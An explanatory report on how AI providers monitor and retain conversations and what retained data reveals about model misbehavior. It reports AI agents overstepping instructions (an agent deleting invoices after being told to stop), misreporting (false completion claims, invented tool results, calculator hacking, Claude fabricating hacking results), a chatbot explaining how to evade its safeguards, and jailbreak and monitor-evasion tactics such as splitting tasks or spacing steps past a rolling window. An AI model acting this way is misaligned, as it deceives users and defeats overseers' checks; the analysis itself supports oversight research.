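### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

Anthropic opened its system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. If the accounting firm used Claude, it would provide storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account. Anthropic would transfer prompts and outputs there and promptly delete its temporary copies. The firm would control the encryption keys, the access rules and the record of who had opened what. Metz reports that customers must keep the text for 30 days, so Anthropic has kept the storage period from its June rule but changed where the data is stored.

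Software then scans the stored text for patterns. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described occasional 15-minute scans to Bloomberg. If the firm used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company would run the safeguards, and the data would stay in its environment. In September, Anthropic said that its systems would analyze a "rolling window" of traffic but did not say how long the window would be. Help Net Security notes that an attacker could try to escape detection by spacing out the steps of an operation, and that the window's length determines how far apart the steps would need to be.

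If the software finds something, it creates a record called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the record includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The firm's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert, without access to the conversation. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company may use the text to train models or classifiers.

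It is less clear how the firm's reviewers read the transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian report on the system's documentation, says that the customer's staff cannot read the encrypted safety records directly. They may need to match the transcript identifiers to logs from the firm's own software. A firm without such logs could receive an alert that it has no easy way to check.

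Those encrypted records may include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, which is the text it produces before it answers or acts. The reasoning could be valuable evidence of misbehavior. If an agent carried on after an instruction to stop, its reasoning might show whether it overlooked the instruction or decided to ignore it.

On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests sent through the Messages API, the basic interface for sending text to Claude. Exame reports that it does not automatically cover data stored by other features, including sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the customer's agent. The accounting firm would therefore have to consider how it had built its agent before relying on the system to monitor that agent.

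Both designs send alerts to a party that may have its own interest in the outcome. This works well when someone steals the firm's access key, because the firm is the victim and wants to know. Anthropic gives such theft as an example of what needs monitoring over time, since requests made with a stolen key can look ordinary one at a time. Sending alerts to that party works less well if the firm itself is doing something harmful and the person reviewing the alert approved the project. Anthropic and OpenAI would still receive their limited signals and could act on the account, but without the text they would find it harder to judge the firm's explanation.

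### When OpenAI can still keep the text

OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for particular customers, after notifying those customers in writing. It has two modes for such cases, which differ greatly in what OpenAI staff can see.

In Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. Automated systems can examine the content, but no person reviews it unless the law requires it. OpenAI does not say in its documentation who holds the encryption keys. The exception for legally required review suggests that someone at OpenAI can at least sometimes obtain readable text, either with the company's own keys or by asking the customer.

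Safety Retention gives OpenAI's staff much more access. OpenAI may use it where reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers detect as potentially violating its policies or the customer's agreement, and may have people read that content. It treats the customer's other content as before.

Safety Retention gives OpenAI's researchers more to read than any of its other arrangements for customers approved for ZDR, but the material is narrowly selected. OpenAI uses the mode only for customers connected with a severe risk, and keeps only exchanges that look like violations. The records could show how a model responds to someone who persistently asks for ransomware, but they would be unlikely to include the accounting firm's agent, because nobody suspected the firm of anything.

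Neither mode is available for OpenAI's agents interface. They cover the two main text interfaces and a newer one called the Decisions API.

### What the developer can see

The table compares the data each arrangement leaves for a developer to study its own model. It excludes suspected child abuse images, which OpenAI keeps for review under all of its arrangements.

| Arrangement | Location of the text | What the developer can see |
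|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard API | OpenAI's logs, up to 30 days | Full text, within its access rules |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Nowhere, apart from data that some features need | Results of checks on single exchanges |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | Category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Results of automated review; text only if the law requires human review |
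| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged content only | Full text of flagged content |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company, 30 days; longer if flagged | Full text of flagged content, through approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, temporary ZDR | Nowhere | Results of real-time classifiers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's storage, 30 days | Alerts without text, and what the customer reports back |

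Alerts that record only a category and a severity can still be useful in large numbers. If alerts about agents exceeding their instructions tripled in the week after an update, an engineer would have good reason to examine the update. But the increase could also come from a change in the monitoring software, or from a large customer starting to use agents for riskier work. If she knew the amount of traffic, she could correct for it. To find out whether the alerts were accurate, she would have to read some of the conversations or rely on people who had.

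Anthropic's design provides for that second route, since customers report back after reviewing a case. If they reliably marked each alert as correct or mistaken, Anthropic could estimate the monitor's precision, the share of flagged cases that are true. It could not use these reports to estimate recall, the share of true cases that get flagged, because customers receive no Safety Case for a conversation the monitor didn't flag. The quality of the reports would also depend on the reviewers, since a large bank can afford a security team to work through the alerts, but a firm of 20 people may close them unread.

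The ban on training causes a similar problem. If the software repeatedly mistakes a bank's routine security tests for attacks, Anthropic cannot use the bank's transcripts to train a better classifier. It would have to write artificial examples from the bank's description or find similar conversations elsewhere.

Gogia saw the two companies' approaches in August as a choice about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI was willing to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved to roughly OpenAI's position for customers that adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It gave up the ability to read flagged text in exchange for monitoring that regulated firms would accept. This means less evidence about Claude than under the June rule, but many of those firms had not been using the new models under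 that rule, so Anthropic would never have had some of the text it gave up.

### Misbehavior that no customer noticed

Suppose the accounting firm's agent from the earlier example keeps deleting invoices after being told to stop, and an employee believes its false report that it has stopped. Whether the developer learns of this depends on what the monitor can read, what it looks for and what it passes on.

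The monitor could probably read enough to detect the false report. When an agent uses tools through an API, the model's output contains the request to delete a file, and the result normally comes back in the next input. The stored exchanges should therefore show the employee's instruction, the deletions and the false report, in order. A check of any single exchange might miss the contradiction, but software that reads the whole task has the information needed to find it. If the monitoring did not cover the agent's session, there would be nothing to compare.

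The companies have been less clear about what the software looks for. OpenAI gave almost exactly this case in August as an example of a risk that develops over time. In September, the signals Anthropic listed for its system were attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials, all of which concern what people do. By the time of the beta, it had widened the description. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the monitoring can also help identify agents that act beyond their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software vulnerability to get into a database without permission. Anthropic had reported three incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

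The agent at the accounting firm had been given permission to delete files and did so after the employee had withdrawn that permission, without breaking into anything. A monitor built to find intrusions could overlook this, while one built to compare an agent's actions with its instructions would probably catch it. Neither announcement contains a full list of alert categories, so readers can't tell from them which kind of monitor each company has built.

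Less dramatic misbehavior is even less likely to trigger an alert. An agent might flatter a manager about a poor business plan or claim to have checked figures that it had only copied. Anthropic says its system looks for serious misuse, and OpenAI presented its own as a response to serious risks. A false claim about checking figures could cost the firm money and greatly interest a researcher without meeting either standard.

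If an alert went out, the developer would learn that an agent had exceeded its instructions, and perhaps the severity rating the software assigned. To find the cause, the developer's engineers would want the instruction, the sequence of actions and any reasoning. OpenAI lets customers share such material, and the accounting firm might do so to get the fault fixed, but it might also hesitate because the transcript contains its clients' invoices and proves that the firm lost them.

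For customers who use the Decisions API under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep "flagged content and a sample of requests" for automated safety review, according to its documentation. OpenAI does not explain there how it draws the sample. If the sample is random, software could look for misbehavior in requests that no classifier had flagged and estimate how common it is. No one would have to read the requests, but without some human check OpenAI could not be sure how often the software was right.

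Stored text also makes it possible to examine a model's earlier behavior. Under ordinary ZDR, the engineer who noticed false reports of success in April would have no earlier text from these customers. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, each customer still holds the last 30 days of text. Anthropic could in principle add a new check to its monitoring software, run it on that text, and count the alerts before and after a recent update. This would probably fall within the permitted purpose of automated safety monitoring, but Anthropic has not said it plans to do this. Customers who agreed to monitoring for hackers might also want to be asked first.

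## How does a conversation come to be flagged?

A flag determines how long Anthropic may keep Mara's deleted chat and whether it can train on it. AI companies publish little about how they decide what to flag, but Microsoft has described its own procedure step by step. Through Azure, its cloud service, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and monitors how customers use them. Software scores the text, anything that scores high gets a second check, and a person may review cases that are still doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their systems in less detail, but the main steps are similar.

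### What the software scores

On Azure, Microsoft runs classifiers on both prompts and outputs to detect categories of harmful content and assign each a severity level. Other software then scores how likely the customer's overall use is to be abuse, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to intend it. A customer who repeatedly tries to jailbreak the model is more likely to get a high score than one who asks a single violent question.

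The system also scores patterns, so a harmless exchange can come under review because of the exchanges around it. According to newer documentation, whose change log ends in October 2025, Microsoft lets human reviewers read text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. The customer is often a company with many users. If a bookshop runs a chatbot on Azure and one visitor repeatedly tries to jailbreak it, the suspicious pattern appears under the bookshop's account.

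Flagging is separate from blocking. Azure's content filter can stop a harmful answer as the model produces it, and Microsoft says it doesn't store prompts or outputs to do this. The monitoring system can flag an exchange that the filter let through.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several detection tools besides classifiers. They include reasoning models, which work through a case in text before giving an answer, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. OpenAI looks at users' behavior as well as their words, including across several conversations. It also acts on reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (updated 4 May 2026).

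Anthropic describes a similar mixture on its transparency page, updated on 23 July 2026. Its classifiers monitor Claude's inputs and outputs, and the newest ones also examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A separate team investigates abuse that may involve many accounts.

All of these systems need a threshold, a score above which they treat something as suspicious. None of the three companies gives its thresholds in these descriptions. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that wherever a company sets the threshold, the system has to separate people who are role-playing or describing a fantasy from people who might be serious. Mara's question about a bank's identity checks could fall on either side. A lower threshold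 would catch more fraudsters, but it would also flag more novelists who are only doing research.

### The second check

Microsoft uses another AI model for the second check by default. Microsoft may sample a customer's flagged exchanges and have this model check whether the first system classified them correctly. If the model is unavailable or its confidence is too low, authorized employees may read the text and confirm or correct the classification. They need a manager's approval each time. Microsoft skips human review for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring, and warns that detection may be less accurate as a result.

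In April 2026, OpenAI said that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. A week later, its content moderation page said only that its team "may review flagged content", so a person may never read some flagged chats.

### What happens to the user

If Microsoft confirms that a customer has crossed its threshold for abuse, it emails the customer. The customer can usually explain or fix the problem, but Microsoft may suspend or end access if the abuse is severe or continues.

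OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flag, give it low priority or escalate the case for closer investigation. The company can also warn the user, stop them from sharing content or ban them, including from any other accounts they hold. Users can appeal. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that OpenAI added two outcomes on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Anthropic may alter a request automatically, issue a warning or a strike, or suspend or ban the user.

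Some cases go to outside authorities. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 CyberTipline reports about child sexual exploitation, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It refers far fewer threats of violence to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI's earlier statement *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

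### What the flags are looking for

The table lists the categories the three companies name in describing their monitoring, and any way the model's own conduct can come under review.

| Company | What flags target | Route for the model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm; repeated jailbreak attempts | None in abuse monitoring |
| OpenAI | Threats, harassment, terrorism and violence, weapons development, illicit activity, destruction of property or systems, evasion of safeguards | None listed |
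| Anthropic | Child exploitation, terrorism and violent extremism, election deception, cyber misuse, attacks on the model's safeguards | User reports; review of Claude's outputs after a public act of violence |

The flags that the companies describe for ordinary enforcement concern harmful content and prohibited uses. None of their lists has a category for a model that deceives or flatters its user, or exceeds its instructions. The companies may have other classifiers that they do not describe, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have announced monitoring of agents for some business customers.

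Scoring the model's outputs doesn't fill this gap. A violence classifier, for example, checks whether an answer contains violent content, not whether it is true. If the invoice agent writes "I stopped as soon as you asked", content classifiers will find no hate, sex, violence or self-harm to flag, even if the statement is false. They are more likely to flag a chatbot that encourages self-harm unprompted, because that misbehavior is also harmful content.

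Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* does advertise a tool for one kind of misbehavior. The tool identifies and corrects hallucinations, which are claims that a model has made up. Microsoft presents it as an option for customers' own applications, separate from its monitoring for abusive customers.

Anthropic's two routes are more useful for studying the model. Its users can report "concerning content or model behavior", so someone who noticed that Claude had lied could report it without having done anything wrong themselves. Anthropic also looks for harmful Claude outputs related to publicly reported acts of violence. Both routes depend on someone outside the company, either a user or the press, noticing something first.

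### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,500 break its usage policy. Its classifier catches 1,200 of these violations and wrongly flags 8,800 other conversations. These figures are invented, and for simplicity every conversation counts as either a violation or not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
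| Does not break it | 8,800 | 989,700 | 998,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 1,200 of the 1,500 conversations that contain violations, a recall of 80%. It flags 10,000 conversations in total, so its precision is 12%, and the other 88% of flagged conversations contain no violation.

This classifier isn't careless. It wrongly flags only 0.88% of the conversations that follow the rules. But there are about 666 of those for every violation, so a small error rate across such a large group produces far more flags than a high success rate in a tiny one. The same calculation can be written with rates:

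precision = (0.80 × 0.0015) ÷ (0.80 × 0.0015 + 0.0088 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.12

If violations were ten times as common and the classifier were just as good, it would make 12,000 correct flags and about 8,700 false ones, and precision would rise to 58%. The rarer the conduct, the larger the share of flags that will be mistakes, unless the provider builds a better classifier.

The provider could raise the threshold, but it would then miss some of the 1,200 violations it now catches. A better classifier can reduce false flags without missing more violations. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). A flagged image was therefore about twice as likely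 to be abusive. The same improvement in the invented example would leave 5,200 flags and raise precision to 23%, so most flags would still be false.

Low precision also explains why companies put a second automated check before human review. If a person needed five minutes for each conversation, reading all 10,000 would take more than 800 hours. An AI reviewer can cheaply dismiss obvious false positives, but it can also dismiss real violations.

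### What a false flag means for an innocent user

Under a rule like Anthropic's, the provider could keep all 8,800 wrongly flagged conversations for up to two years, even if users had deleted them, and these would make up most of what it preserved.

The risk to one user also grows with each conversation. If each innocent conversation had a 0.88% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, someone who had 100 of them would have about a 59% chance of at least one false flag. Real flags are unlikely to be independent, and probably cluster among people whose work or worries involve dangerous subjects, such as crime writers, nurses and security researchers. Someone who only asks for recipes may never get one. Leyton-Brown gives two examples from older systems: automatic reporting of child abuse images has caught parents who photographed their child in the bath, and no-fly lists have barred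 innocent people who then struggled to get their names removed.

A provider could limit the harm by releasing a conversation from extended storage once a reviewer cleared it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not promise this in their descriptions of monitoring and review. OpenAI says that reviewers can dismiss a flag and that it will reverse an enforcement action after a successful appeal, but not what happens to the stored text in either case. In its 30-day rule for business customers, Anthropic does not say whether a reviewer's decision can end the longer storage of flagged text. Google's three-year limit begins with human review, whatever the reviewer concludes.

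Microsoft comes closest to such a promise. It says its monitoring system does not store text that goes through automated review, so the review leaves no extra copy to delete if the AI reviewer clears an exchange. It makes no such statement about the text it stores for human reviewers.

Providers have reasons to keep some cleared conversations. A safety team needs examples of false flags to measure and improve its classifier's precision, and an exchange that looks harmless today may later turn out to be part of an attack. Neither purpose obviously requires keeping all 8,800. A random sample of several hundred would give a good estimate of precision, and the provider could delete the rest on the ordinary schedule.

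### What OpenAI's reviewers decided about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed six people at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They concluded that the user had broken the usage policy, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for referring an account to the police.

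Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI defended its caution, saying that referrals raise privacy concerns and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

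Because flags have low precision, that defense is more reasonable than it may look after a massacre. If violent fantasies are common and attacks are rare, most people reported to the police under such a rule will be harmless. But the reviewers in this case had also read the material and found it serious enough for a ban, so they needed to compare this user with others banned for violence. OpenAI has not published how many of those users there are or what became of them.

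OpenAI has since made it easier to refer a user. A user can now meet its criteria for imminent risk without discussing a target, a weapon or a time, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. She said only that the changes were made "several months ago", and OpenAI had not told Global News exactly when. She also promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact, periodically assess the thresholds in the automated systems, and improve detection of banned users who return. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account only after the name became public.

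CityNews reported in March that the Canadian side had also asked OpenAI to review cases it had already flagged and make sure the police knew about any that needed reporting. Extended retention helps with such a review, because OpenAI can apply its new criteria only to conversations it still has.

In September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the decision not to tell the police. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has tested the claims and that the duty to warn at the center of the case has never been applied to an AI company.

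### A decision about the user

OpenAI's reviewers had to answer two questions about Van Rootselaar, and both concerned the user. O'Leary does not mention a third question about whether ChatGPT had responded as OpenAI intended. In September 2026, an American journalist published some of Van Rootselaar's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards, which is model misbehavior that any developer would want to find. The exchanges may have been in the second account, so they do not show that the reviewers in 2025 saw the problem and ignored it.

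Even a reviewer who saw such an exchange might record it only as evidence against the user. If a user asks how to evade a safeguard and the model explains, a reviewer deciding whether to ban him would focus on the request and use the answer mainly to judge how much harm he could now do. A researcher studying the model would be interested in the answer itself. OpenAI says it strengthens its models in response to how people use them, so reviewers may well pass such answers on to the engineers who train the models, but it doesn't describe that as part of the review.

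The same focus may affect what the company discloses. Rijo recounts the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. The man's lawyer, who denies his guilt, argues that investigators received only his queries, not ChatGPT's replies. A defense lawyer has an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, neither the police nor the court can tell from this record whether the chatbot discouraged the man, went along with him or suggested some of the plans itself.

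### Monitors for a developer's own agents

Developers can design a monitor to check the agent rather than the user when the users are their own employees. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a program is rarely a suspect, so the monitor can focus on whether the agent did what she asked. It would compare her instructions with the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the report it gave at the end. It could also read the agent's reasoning if the log includes it.

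The steps would be much the same, with a score, a threshold, a second check and a human reviewer, but the reviewer would decide what to do about the model. The company might take away the agent's access to certain files, change how it trains the next version or stop using the agent for some tasks. This monitor would be designed to detect behavior like the false report about the deleted invoices, which no published enforcement category covers.

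If misbehavior is rare, most flags would still be false, for the same reason that they are when violations are rare. But the company has not promised its employees that it will delete an agent's working records after 30 days, so it can keep the sessions that the monitor did not flag and check some of them too. The main limitation is that engineers mostly ask for code. An agent that behaves well in a company's own software projects could still flatter a lonely user or give a novelist like Mara false information about how banks work.

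## What have developers learned about their models from retained conversations?

Developers have to examine conversations with lonely users or novelists to find out whether a chatbot flatters the former or misinforms the latter. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several studies of stored conversations. Some used conversations from accounts under investigation for misuse, and others used large samples of ordinary chats or chats that users had rated. The companies found different kinds of misbehavior in these sources, and only some of the sources let them estimate how common it was. Outsiders can't check most of the companies' findings because the conversations are private.

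### False results in a hacking campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful of them.

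The hackers got around Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them. From the pace and volume of requests, it estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that critics doubt this claim.

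The investigators also found that Claude had misled the hackers. According to Anthropic, it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". For instance, it claimed to have obtained login credentials, which turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The hackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

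Claude's false claims resemble the invoice agent's report that it had stopped deleting files. Anthropic found the false claims while investigating something else, probably because it needed to know which of the claimed break-ins were real before it warned the victims. Claude had also written detailed notes on the systems it found and the credentials it collected, which investigators could in principle compare with the results of its login attempts.

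The case shows that Claude can invent results during a long autonomous task. Anthropic says this happened "frequently" but doesn't report how many sessions it examined or how many contained false claims, so the rate is unknown. It also gives no figure for ordinary programmers who use the same agent. They might see fewer invented results, since they aren't asking Claude to break into systems that may be impossible to enter.

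Anthropic also does not say whether the investigation depended on text it would otherwise have deleted. Ten days of work fits within a 30-day retention window, but a campaign that ran unnoticed for months would not. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers for cyberattacks and working on earlier detection. The measures it lists are all aimed at attackers, not at Claude's habit of inventing results.

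### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a way to estimate, before a new model's release, how often the model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a stored conversation with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A third model then grades that reply for a particular kind of misbehavior.

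The researchers do this for a large random sample of conversations. Their forecast is the share of replies that contain the misbehavior, adjusted slightly so that it stays above zero when the sample contains no cases. If K of N replies contain the misbehavior, the forecast is (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

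Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior and took the dishonesty categories, with small changes, from an OpenAI project on "production evaluations" published in December 2025.

The sample contains only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so Mara's chats would not be in it. The researchers also left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. They don't say whether they included flagged chats from users who had allowed training.

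The table gives some of their results for GPT-5.4, with the rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| States something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished a task it has not finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
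| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Produces disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

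The four most common misbehaviors in GPT-5.4 were all forms of dishonesty. Each occurred more than 200 times per 100,000 replies, while the most common kind of disallowed content occurred 110 times. OpenAI's published enforcement categories don't cover any of the four. False claims to have finished a task, which the engineer noticed in April, appeared in about one reply in 390.

These rates depend heavily on the graders. If a grader wrongly marked one honest reply in 1,000, it would add about 100 false cases per 100,000, a large part of the 259 for unfinished tasks. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had previously validated, but acknowledge that these may be imperfect. A successful forecast doesn't show that the rates are accurate, because the same grader scores both the replayed and the real replies, and the two rates could agree even if both were too high.

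#### How good the forecasts were

The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 cases per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

For disallowed content, Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in seven.

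Replay did less well when compared with the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, such as invented tool results, which tripled. Developers would most want a warning about these categories, but they can't know in advance which ones they will be.

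The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the method. They had not yet looked at the real results, so the revised forecasts were blind, though not strictly made before the release. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made replay look less impressive.

The largest error was for the browser trick, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the real product, including differences in how tools behaved. If they had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

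Calculator hacking is also the researchers' best evidence that replaying conversations can uncover a new kind of misalignment. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and their automated audit found it when they later examined replayed conversations for that model. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before releasing the model. It was the only new kind they identified in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so there is little evidence on how many others the audit would miss.

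#### What replay needs from storage

Real conversations have an advantage over invented test prompts because models often recognize tests and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled as tests 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and almost 100% of those from conventional tests.

Replay requires a broad sample of conversations, but developers may not have to keep them for long. Williams and colleagues used conversations from periods of up to three months and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have worked better. A developer could therefore do much of this work while keeping conversations only briefly, provided it kept ordinary conversations as well as flagged ones.

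The engineer investigating January's false reports could use the same method, giving January's model the opening parts of April's conversations instead of invented test prompts. She would have to assume that users asked for similar things in both months. That would often be reasonable, because changes in what users asked caused fairly small errors in OpenAI's study.

Replay can't detect very rare faults, however. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also examines only one reply at a time, so it may miss problems that develop over several turns.

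Outside researchers can make rougher but still useful forecasts from public data, without any exception to a privacy promise. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

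### Conversations about personal problems

Some misbehavior only becomes apparent over a whole conversation, and the user may welcome it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for three examples in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025: distorting a user's beliefs about reality, making moral judgments for the user, and taking over personal decisions. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarizes patterns in chats without showing researchers the text.

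A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the severity of the rest. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale. The first step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because the researchers thought Claude should not empower those users. The sample therefore largely left out the kind of conversation that a store of flagged chats would contain.

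In about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), Claude showed a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or providing fabricated information. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such conversations each day.

Some users told Claude that they were being stalked or secretly watched. It replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with what users already believed than by inventing facts.

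The researchers use the word "potential" because they usually couldn't see what users did afterward. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed not to reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, because many people would not return to the same chat to report what happened.

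Some of what the study counts is not clearly misbehavior, though confirming a delusion is a much clearer case. If a user asks Claude to write every text to their girlfriend and Claude does, the study may count this as taking over personal decisions, even though Claude only did what the user asked.

Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. A company that studied only its own engineers' use of an agent would see very few of these conversations. An enforcement team would probably see few of them too, because a frightened person who asks Claude whether the neighbors are spying on him isn't breaking any rule.

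#### OpenAI's figures on distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress and how much a recent update had improved the model's responses. The table shows these estimates.

| Sign of distress | Users active in a week | Messages | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
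| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The first two columns of figures describe users, who may be in a crisis and still receive an excellent answer. Only the last column describes ChatGPT's conduct, and it gives just the relative change. A 65% fall could mean that undesired replies dropped from 10% of these conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates for real traffic.

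OpenAI published absolute scores for a set of deliberately difficult conversations. On those about mental health, an automated grader judged 92% of the updated model's answers acceptable, compared with 27% before the update. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic. Even clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time when they rated responses.

OpenAI doesn't say whether its estimates of real traffic include chats from users who had opted out of training, or chats its enforcement systems had flagged. Suicidal users' chats seem more likely than most to be flagged, so OpenAI may have undercounted the most serious cases if it left flagged chats out.

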